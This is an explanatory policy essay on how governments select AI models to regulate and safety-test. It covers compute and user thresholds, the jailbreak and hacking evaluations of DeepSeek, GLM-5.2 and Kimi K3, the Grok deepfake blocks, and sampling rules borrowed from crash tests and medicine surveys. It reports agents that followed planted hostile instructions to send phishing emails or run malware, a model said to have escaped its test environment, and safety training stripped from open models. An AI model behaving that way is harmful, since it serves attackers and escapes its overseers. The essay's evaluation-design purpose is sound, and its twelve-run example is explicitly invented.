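The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest this by showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose the risk.

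Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation from its size and the amount of text used to train it:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters active at one time × tokens of training text

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens (words or parts of words) for V3, the model on which it built R1. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold, while the small Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³, or 7% of it. The modified copy of Llama 3.1 8B that answered nearly everything in October's terrorism benchmark is therefore also far below the threshold.

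Modified copies of larger models can also fall outside the rule, because removing safety training takes very little computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Removing the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B would take far less.

Regulators still have good reasons to count computation. A developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, and can't lower it by training the model to refuse test questions. The European Commission can also correct for some of the gaps by adjusting the threshold or designating further models. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users among the grounds for designation. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business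 users in the EU have access to it. A cheap model like R1 could therefore come under the stricter rules because of its popularity, but only if the Commission decided to designate it.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOPs. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the DeepSeek and Llama models above reaches the compute threshold.

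### Laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of how capable any AI model involved is. The social network X is on the Commission's list of very large platforms, so the law also covers Grok where it operates inside X. A separate chatbot app comes under these duties only if it counts as a platform or search engine, and a model running on someone's laptop doesn't.

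A single count for the whole EU can also hide heavy use in a small country. If everyone in Malta used the same chatbot, they would make up little more than 1% of the threshold.

Since January 2025, Malaysia has required a licence for social media and messaging services with at least eight million registered users in the country. X told the regulator that it had fewer, which would exempt it from the Malaysian requirement even though it was large enough for the strictest European rules.

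### A threshold for hacking ability

The United States has chosen to test capability directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, instructs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

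A hacking threshold fits the order's purpose of giving defenders time to prepare. It would identify an efficient model that computation thresholds miss, but not a model that encourages self-harm and can't hack.

The resulting framework also leaves out open models already released. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including such models. It cites security researchers who said Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although the model didn't break into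 any outside system.

Officials may have considered a threshold that changes as competing models do. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026) discusses a Washington Post report of 13 July about using the best Chinese open models as a reference point for releasing American ones. According to a secondary account, a US model no more capable than the reference could have a simpler release process. None of this is policy, and there is little public evidence for it.

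Such a rule could give odd results. In one 32-step simulated cyberattack, the best Chinese open model in early July reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, reached step 17. If this simulation had set the reference line, an American model that reached step 14 would have needed a full review before Moonshot released K3's weights and a simpler one afterwards, even though the model hadn't changed.

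| Rule | What it counts | Example above the threshold | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or designation | Llama 3.1 405B | A modified Llama 3.1 8B |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs, with extra duties for large companies | The largest flagship models | Llama 3.1 405B |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | X, including Grok inside it | A chatbot popular only in Malta |
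| Malaysian licensing rule | 8 million registered users in Malaysia | WhatsApp | X, by its own count |
| US executive order | Classified hacking score, with voluntary participation | The best closed models, if their developers take part | A permissive model that can't hack |

Other parts of the law have no threshold. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans two more practices, and that these bans have applied since 2 December. They concern child abuse material and sexual images made without consent. A ban on a practice can cover small models as well as large ones, but someone still has to find the products that violate it.

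The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive oversight of an AI system when the same provider makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One office can therefore examine both a chatbot app and the model it runs on. This arrangement does not cover apps built on another company's model.

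### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get R1 to answer harmful requests. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark and used software that automatically searches for ways past a model's safeguards. The software succeeded on all 50 prompts, and the assessment cost less than $50. Cisco called the results "alarming" and wrote that they contrasted "starkly" with those of other leading models.

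SecurityWeek names the five other models in the comparison. The table gives the results from Cisco's chart, some of which news reports repeated.

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

The gap between R1 and Llama is two prompts out of 50, which could easily be chance. The seven-prompt gap between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its "Safety and Security"* noted that R1 hadn't done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. R1's failure rate was 69 percentage points above the average for Claude and o1-preview, but 9 points above the average for Llama and GPT-4o.

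Cisco had a good reason to emphasise o1. Both o1 and R1 were reasoning models with similar performance, and a company choosing between them would want to know that o1 resisted most attacks. But for a company choosing an open-weight model to run on its own computers, the more useful comparison was with Llama, which offered almost no more protection than R1.

The comparison also weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much computation to train as V3, yet it failed nearly as often as R1. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safeguards, as a reader suggested in a comment on Cisco's article.

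These figures are too old to guide a choice of model today. Cisco's own later research also suggests that a single ranking can mislead. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods.

### Three DeepSeek models and four American ones

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a much larger evaluation in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

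When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, by placing hostile instructions where the agents would find them. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on US frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malicious software inside a simulation.

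Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the four American models tested came from only two companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* pointed out that they didn't include Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. They also didn't include Meta's Llama, which had failed nearly as often as R1 in Cisco's test.

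Adding one such model probably wouldn't have overturned the security finding. If a fifth American model had complied 80% of the time and the others had averaged 8%, the American average would have risen to 22.4%, still far below 94%. The evaluation is good evidence that these DeepSeek models were easier to misuse than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but weaker evidence about American models in general.

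CAISI had reasons to choose DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate frontier models from China and to study the security and adoption of foreign systems, and downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. For a ministry in Ethiopia, where DeepSeek may be popular, an evaluation of DeepSeek is more useful than another test of a flagship that few people there pay for. However, CAISI ran copies of the models on its own computers, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Most Ethiopians who use DeepSeek probably use the free app, which CAISI didn't test.

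The result also depends on which DeepSeek model the testers choose. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and 45.3% against V3.2-Speciale, a variant for harder reasoning problems. Without an attack, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. A government could honestly report either variant's results as a finding about "DeepSeek V3.2".

### Which model is the fair price comparison

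CAISI also concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek cost more to use than comparable US models. It compared the best DeepSeek model with one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, and found that the US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, but when one price is 35% lower than another, the higher price is about 54% more than the lower one.

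CAISI (2026) got the opposite result when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This time CAISI explained how it chose the American model for the price comparison. It excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

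For capability, CAISI compared V4 Pro with the best US models and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI's scoring system combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, and a model that scores 200 points higher has roughly three times the odds of solving a given task.

| US model | Its score | V4 Pro's score | Difference in the odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|
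| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 800 | About 12 times higher for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 800 | About 3 times higher for Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 800 | About 1.3 times higher for V4 Pro |

A defence agency tracking the frontier needs the first row, but a hospital in Lagos with a small budget may need only the last, where V4 Pro looks like a slightly better model that usually costs less. CAISI deserves credit for publishing both comparisons.

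The choice of benchmarks mattered too. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI often selects models by capability even when few people use them. In November 2025, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which was then the most capable Chinese model but had relatively few downloads. NIST's list includes evaluations from April to August 2026 of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A reader who relied on those evaluations would learn a lot about weaknesses in Chinese models but very little about Grok.

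### With filters and without

A government can also change a comparison by deciding which safeguards to leave on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually clear about which ones it used. CAISI switched off the additional filters around the American models to measure capability, then tested those models as the public gets them to measure safeguards. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without extra filters, as a business hosting its own copy might, and warned that Z.ai's API could give different results.

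GLM-5.2 didn't match the impression that DeepSeek had given a year earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, though it withstood CAISI's custom attacks less well than the American closed models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that required turning software flaws into working attacks, without a malicious explanation, it refused none. A ministry would think the safeguards were good if it saw only the results for openly malicious requests, but would think they hardly existed if it saw only the results for the practical tasks.

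CAISI didn't test any copies with the safety training removed, so it describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

### Seventeen steps out of 32

The British and American governments had a chance to make the same comparison together when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, and the two countries' institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

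The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes' other test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
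|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The institutes concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. That is correct as a comparison of maximum capability, which they were trying to measure when they disabled the extra safeguards around the American models. K3's launch had naturally raised the question of how quickly China was catching up.

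A criminal faces a different comparison, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards switched on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. On the crude assumption that a blocked attempt achieves nothing, the average number of steps gives a break-even point:

17 ÷ 28.5 ≈ 60%

If the American safeguards stop more than about 40% of attempts, an attacker would get further on average with K3. For completing the whole attack, K3 is the better choice only if the safeguards stop at least about 85% of attempts. K3 finished the simulation in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models in earlier tests finished it in six and seven of ten. The 85% figure is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

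The institutes also assessed K3's abilities without comparing it to other models. They judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the finding doesn't apply to a well-protected bank. But for a small lender in Nairobi with an old network, the finding matters more than the gap between K3 and the leading American models.

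K3 also looks stronger when compared with slightly weaker American models. It scored 32% overall on ExploitBench. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. That puts K3 6 points behind Opus 4.8 but 25 behind Mythos Preview. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, as GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21% in the first report to 24% in the second.

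Other writers drew different conclusions from K3. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, wrote that K3 was within one generation of American frontier models by independent measures. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) stressed that K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price. Both descriptions are compatible with the government assessment, which covered only hacking and used few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

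### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia acted against a single product, Grok, without waiting for a benchmark. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia temporarily blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia restricted it the next day, and the Philippines soon followed.

Indonesia's communications minister described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and objected that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access later in January and Indonesia did so in early February, after X promised or introduced further safeguards.

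The regulators didn't need to compare Grok with other models because they had direct evidence of harm from a product that people in their countries were using. The usual ways of selecting models might not have led them to the same decision. A test of hacking ability would have missed the problem. A test of the most permissive models might have started with downloadable image generators, which can refuse even fewer requests than Grok but don't show their images to a social network's users.

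A usage-weighted average could also have missed it. Suppose Grok handled 3% of image requests and complied with 80% of the harmful ones, while every other product complied with 5%. The average would be 7.3%, below a limit of 10%.

Acting on one product had drawbacks. The blocks stopped people from using all of Grok, although the complaints were about images, and people could probably get around them with a VPN. A comparison with other image tools could have shown whether Grok was unusually permissive or whether the regulators should have acted on other tools too. But people would have kept making the images during the testing.

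### Did the tests change any decisions?

Officials often mention test results, but that doesn't show that the results changed what they did. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data. Cisco published its safety test, which DeepSeek failed, a day later. Someone who remembers only the rough timing could easily assume that the test led to the block.

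The influence of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation is harder to judge. Lutnick cited it as proof that foreign AI is dangerous, but the government already wanted to compete with China and had ordered the evaluation for that reason. Axios quoted a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", which suggests it reinforced an existing view. Axios later reported that the administration had considered making American companies accept liability if they hosted Chinese models, and that officials had discussed trade restrictions and a security advisory. Axios did not link any of these ideas to CAISI's results.

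The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't seem to have changed a decision either. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, four days after the institutes reported that its safeguards hadn't prevented attempted attacks. The White House framework still left released open models alone in August. Just Security wrote that K3's launch sent arguments about restricting Chinese models "into overdrive", but pointed to the model's high scores on industry benchmarks and its low price, not to the government's tests.

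In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht observed that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve a particular test result before release. Leicht argues that one reason evaluations so often have no effect is that officials get used to ignoring warnings when companies keep releasing models after worrying results and no disaster follows. Leicht also argues that people read the same result in opposite ways. Those who already fear a model see proof of a dangerous ability, while sceptics reply that the testers asked it to misbehave.

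The K3 results leave room for this kind of disagreement. Supporters of restrictions can cite the completed network attack, while opponents can cite the gap between K3 and the leading American models. Leicht proposes that somebody turn the results into a clear recommendation about release, even if the testers don't. The joint assessment contains no such recommendation.

The June executive order is the clearest case of a test with a built-in consequence, because a model's hacking score determines whether the framework covers it. But this case is hard to study. The benchmarks are classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models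 it covered.

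## Designing and reporting a sample of models

A small national institute can avoid many of these disputes if it decides which models to test, and writes down why, before it sees any results. It could follow nine steps:

1. Name the decision that the results will inform, such as whether to warn parents about a chatbot.
2. Define the people it concerns. They may be users, such as teenagers in one country, or wrongdoers, such as fraudsters with a laptop and no technical training.
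3. List the products and models those people can get, including assistants in messaging apps and on cheap phones.
4. Sort the list into the most used, the most capable and the most permissive. A model can belong to more than one group.
5. Include the leading products with certainty, and choose among the rest by a written rule.
6. Test the versions people receive, in the languages they use.
7. Report each group separately.
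8. Recalculate any usage-weighted rate with different usage shares, to see whether the conclusion changes.
9. Set dates and events that will trigger a new test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes Kenya's. It tells evaluators to settle their purpose first because that shapes every later choice. But the guidance mostly concerns capability tests and leaves out refusal testing. Regulators of cars and medicines have more experience choosing samples.

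### The typical car and the most basic one

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can't crash-test every car on sale. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, archived in 2004, it picks new vehicles with high predicted sales, structural changes or improved safety equipment, and buys them from dealerships as a customer would. For the 2025 model year, NHTSA selected 37 vehicles. Their results, together with earlier ones for models that hadn't changed significantly, would provide ratings for about 87% of the new fleet. A short list can therefore cover most use if it starts with the bestsellers.

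A car model may come with different equipment, much as a chatbot comes in tiers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private American body, usually tests a "typically equipped" version in the most popular body style. IIHS judges popularity mainly from counts of insurance policies, according to its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021).

Latin NCAP, which rates cars sold in Latin America and the Caribbean, tests the version with the most basic safety equipment. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, if a model is sold without airbags in any country in the region, Latin NCAP tests that version. The manufacturer can sponsor a test of a better-equipped version only if that version becomes the standard throughout the region.

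Either rule could work for chatbots. The IIHS rule is suited to estimating what most people encounter. The Latin NCAP rule protects people who get the cheapest version and gives companies a reason to improve it. Under that rule, a company that wanted a rating for its paid tier would first have to give free users the same safeguards.

IIHS also limits which body styles can share a rating. Sedans and hatchbacks generally can, but a station wagon can share their rating only if the manufacturer supplies drawings showing that the structure and restraints are comparable. A similar rule would stop an AI company from applying its flagship model's score to a smaller model without evidence. Models from the same company can differ greatly, as Google's did in how often they cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

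Testing only popular models can miss rare but severe dangers. NHTSA's *Vehicle Information for the General Public* (2025) describes a request from four households for information on how well safety features work when a car slides under a truck. NHTSA replied that its programme focuses on frequent types of crash and that this type is rare. But large trucks made up 9.6% of the vehicles in fatal crashes in 2022, compared with 3.9% in crashes that caused injuries. An institute that tests popular chatbots should therefore also test some permissive models.

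### Three ways to sample medicines

WHO's *Guidelines on the conduct of surveys of the quality of medicines* (2016) compares several ways to choose the shops and clinics where inspectors collect medicines. It also advises inspectors to concentrate on the medicines that pose the most risk. The table adds the nearest equivalent for AI.

| Approach | How inspectors choose | Equivalent for AI | What the result can show |
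|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | By judgement, without a complete list of outlets | Models the tester knows and can reach | That a problem exists, but not how common it is |
| Random | By chance, from a complete list | Products drawn by chance from a list of those people use | How common a problem is, with a margin of error |
| Risk-based | Where harm is most likely or would be worst | Permissive models, or products popular with children | Where to act first |

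Convenience and risk-based sampling overlap because regulators often use their judgement to target high-risk outlets. WHO still expects regulators to follow defined rules, and to report how they found the outlets and what proportion of all outlets these represent. It also warns that a convenience sample may contain no bad medicines even when some are on sale.

A random sample represents only the list it is drawn from. A random survey of private pharmacies is of little use for studying a medicine that most patients get from public clinics. Similarly, a random sample from Hugging Face would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. When two products account for most use, it makes more sense to include both than to sample at random.

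The guidelines also distinguish samples from importers' warehouses, which show what manufacturers supply, from samples collected near the point of sale, which are closest to what patients take. Testing a chatbot through its API is roughly like sampling from the warehouse, and testing it through the app is like sampling at a pharmacy. If a chatbot does badly in the app, the institute can repeat the test through the API to find out whether the problem is in the model or in what the company has built around it.

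### Where the comparison fails

A company can replace the model inside a chatbot overnight, whereas a car's body changes little after a crash test. People can also copy a modified open-weight model for almost nothing, without creating the sales record that a car purchase would. A criminal may well look for the model that refuses the fewest requests, while drivers don't look for the car most likely to injure them.

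Leaving out a small brand is also less serious for cars than for chatbots, because an untested chatbot may not have met any standard. NHTSA points out that the manufacturer of an untested car must still certify that it meets federal safety standards.

### Twelve test runs

Suppose an institute has the budget for twelve test runs, each using one version of one model in one language. In its country, a product called Alpha accounts for 55% of chatbot use, and Beta, an assistant inside a messaging app, accounts for 25%. Of Alpha's use, 80% is on the free tier.

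The institute uses six runs to test versions of these two products, three to test frontier models, and three to test permissive models. The frontier runs measure how many scam-writing tasks a model can complete in the national language, because foreign institutes already publish hacking results in English. The other nine runs each use 200 harmful requests. All the results are invented.

| Run | Group | What the institute tests | Result |
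|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading | Alpha, free tier, national language | 8% failure rate |
| 2 | Leading | Alpha, free tier, English | 5% failure rate |
| 3 | Leading | Alpha, paid tier, national language | 4% failure rate |
| 4 | Leading | Beta, adult account, national language | 30% failure rate |
| 5 | Leading | Beta, adult account, English | 12% failure rate |
| 6 | Leading | Beta, teenager's account, national language | 22% failure rate |
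| 7 | Frontier | Most capable closed model | 85% of tasks completed |
| 8 | Frontier | Second most capable closed model | 80% of tasks completed |
| 9 | Frontier | Most capable open-weight model | 70% of tasks completed |
| 10 | Permissive | The model from run 9, without added filters | 15% failure rate |
| 11 | Permissive | A modified copy of that model | 95% failure rate |
| 12 | Permissive | A small modified model that runs on a laptop | 97% failure rate |

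The average of the nine failure rates is 32%, but no group of users experiences that rate. Reporting the groups separately is much more useful. Beta is far less safe than Alpha, and worse in the national language than in English. Beta's protections for teenagers help, but it still complies with more than a fifth of their harmful requests. Runs 9 to 11 show what one open-weight model can do, how often the original version complies, and how much that rate changes once someone removes the safety training.

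### If the usage shares are wrong

Suppose the government will act if the two leading products have a combined failure rate above 20% for adults writing in the national language. Alpha's rate is 7.2% after weighting its free and paid tiers by use, so:

combined rate = 7.2% + (30% − 7.2%) × Beta's share of the two products' use

Beta accounts for 25 of the 80 percentage points, or about 31%, which gives a combined rate of 14.3%. With 200 requests per run, chance could move that rate by about three points either way, which would still leave it below the limit.

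But the usage shares may come from website visits, which miss people who talk to Beta inside the messaging app. If a phone survey instead puts Beta at 50% of all use and Alpha at 30%, the combined rate is 21.5%, above the limit. The institute should publish both results and the point at which the conclusion changes. Here, the two products exceed the limit if Beta has more than about 56% of their combined use. Readers who trust a different usage source can then check whether the conclusion still holds.

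The remaining 20% of use goes to products the institute didn't test. With the original shares, those products would need an average failure rate of more than about 43% to push the rate for the whole market above 20%. That is possible, so the institute shouldn't describe 14.3% as the national rate. It can still contact Beta's maker, because Beta's 30% failure rate doesn't depend on usage data.

Companies could supply better figures. Each year, NHTSA asks about 21 carmakers for information on some 600 models, including projected sales, which it treats as confidential. Participation is voluntary, and NHTSA usually gets no data on luxury brands such as Lamborghini. It estimates that answering takes 15 hours per model and costs the industry about $692,000 a year in labour. An AI institute could offer the same confidentiality and ask how many users each tier has and which model answers most of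 their messages. Some companies would probably decline, especially those without an office in the country.

### A consumer office and a security agency

The same twelve runs would suit other agencies badly.

| What the agency tests | National institute | Consumer-protection office | Security agency, for cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the two leading products | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Smaller products with local users | 0 | 3 | 0 |
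| Frontier models | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Permissive models | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The consumer office mainly needs to know what ordinary customers get. Its eight runs on Alpha and Beta could cover another local language and more account types, and three more could test smaller products popular with children or people in debt. The office would use its one permissive run on an uncensored chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. It can rely on other people's tests for frontier models.

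The security agency would report the worst result in each group, not an average. It could also send 20 requests ten times each in a 200-request run, to find out whether persistence works. If its concern were terrorism, it should move three of the frontier runs to Alpha and Beta, because attackers in the recorded cases have mostly used ordinary chatbots.

### When companies know what is coming

Any company with a leading product can guess that the institute will test it. NHTSA publishes the names of the cars it has selected, which does little harm when it buys them from dealers. An AI developer could respond to such a list by changing its model the same week.

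If Beta's maker improves its safeguards for everyone before the test, the public benefits, but it might improve only the answers to the test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. The institute could also replace 50 of its 200 requests for each new test. If Beta then failed on 10% of the old requests and 30% of the new ones, its maker might have prepared for the old set, or the new requests might be harder to refuse. Trying both sets on an open-weight model released before either was written would help distinguish between these explanations.

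Medicine inspectors have a similar problem. WHO warns that if they keep returning to the same shops, the owners may notice and change their behaviour. Where sellers might have something to hide, it suggests using "mystery shoppers" who behave like ordinary customers. An AI institute can do the same by opening ordinary accounts in the country without telling the company which accounts belong to it. It can publish its selection rule in advance but keep the names of the smaller products private until the results are out.

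A company may also offer the institute a special version to test. Testing it can be useful for measuring capability before release, but shouldn't replace testing the version on sale. WHO's *Considerations for requesting analysis of medicines samples* (2018) similarly warns that medicine samples selected by manufacturers "may not provide a true picture of product quality".

### Spending less

Paying native speakers to check a sample of the responses is fairly cheap, as it was for *TukaBench*. Staff time would cost much more, particularly for products without an API, where someone may have to type in the requests.

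Neighbouring countries that share a language could also share the six frontier and permissive runs, because those models are the same everywhere. Each country would still pay for its own six runs on the leading products, so four countries would need 30 runs in total instead of 48.

If the institute only needs to know whether a product exceeds a limit, it can sometimes stop testing early. In lot quality assurance sampling, as WHO describes it, inspectors stop once they have found too many outlets selling bad medicines. For a limit of 20%, the institute could set the cut-off at 50 failures in 200 requests, which a product exactly at the limit would reach only about 5% of the time. A product that complied with half of the requests would reach it after about 100. The institute has to send the requests in random order, and stopping early gives it a less precise failure rate.

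Academic testers may need help paying for API access. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders cover this cost and require researchers to disclose which models and settings they used.

### What to write down

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. The table shows the items most relevant to the choice of model, with entries the institute might write for run 4.

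| Item | What it covers | Entry for run 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact model name the provider discloses | Beta assistant; the company doesn't name the model |
| 2 | Provider and means of access | Beta's maker; messaging app on an Android phone |
| 3 | Dates of access or testing | 2–6 November 2026 |
| 4 | Tier, and the reason for choosing it | Free; there is no paid tier |
| 5 | Whether the results describe the frontier, a deployed product or one tier | Deployed product |
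| 6 | Models used for comparison, with versions | Alpha, free and paid tiers |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | Unknown; users can't change it |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion matches the evidence | Applies to adults using Beta in the national language |

Items 8 to 12 cover reasoning effort, tools, supporting software, prompts, and sampling settings, including the number of runs. These can greatly change the results but have less to do with the choice of model.

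Gringras and Salahshoor treat items 1, 5 and 7 as a minimum, and propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of them. A paper could meet all three in about two sentences. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini and presented the result as the limit of what AI can do would fail item 5, but it would pass if it described the model as a deployed product.

The checklist's separate specification has a different minimum, items 1 and 3, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. Any minimum for safety tests of consumer products should include the date of access, because "Beta" may refer to a different model a month later. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, for projects that use language models, already makes this date a core item.

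A larger gap in VERSIO-AI, for anyone choosing a sample, is that none of its 13 item titles mentions why a company or model family was chosen, although item 4 covers the choice of tier. A researcher could fill in every item for four small models without mentioning that they were the cheapest available. The titles also omit regional use and whether the provider's safety filters were on. These omissions are understandable in a checklist for capability tests, but a safety institute should add the missing details.

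The addition for run 4 could be short: "We chose Beta because it is one of the two most used chatbots in the country, with 25% of use according to website visits and 50% according to a phone survey. We left its filters on. We did not test the smaller products, which have about 20% of use." A reader could then disagree with the choice without guessing the reason.

### When to test again

NHTSA can reuse a crash rating until a car changes significantly, and carmakers redesign cars slowly. For AI, the institute could repeat the runs on leading products every six months, and sooner if one of these events occurs:

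- A company announces a new model behind Alpha or Beta.
- Beta's share of the two products' use passes 56%, or a phone company starts including Alpha's paid tier in its contracts.
- An open-weight model completes 85% of the scam-writing tasks, matching the best closed model in the first round.
- Police or doctors report serious harm involving a product that the institute hasn't tested.

Companies don't always announce a new model, so the institute could also send Beta the same 20 private requests each month. A rise from 6 requests complied with in November to 8 in December would be weak evidence of a change, but a rise from 6 to 14 would be hard to attribute to chance and would justify an immediate full run.
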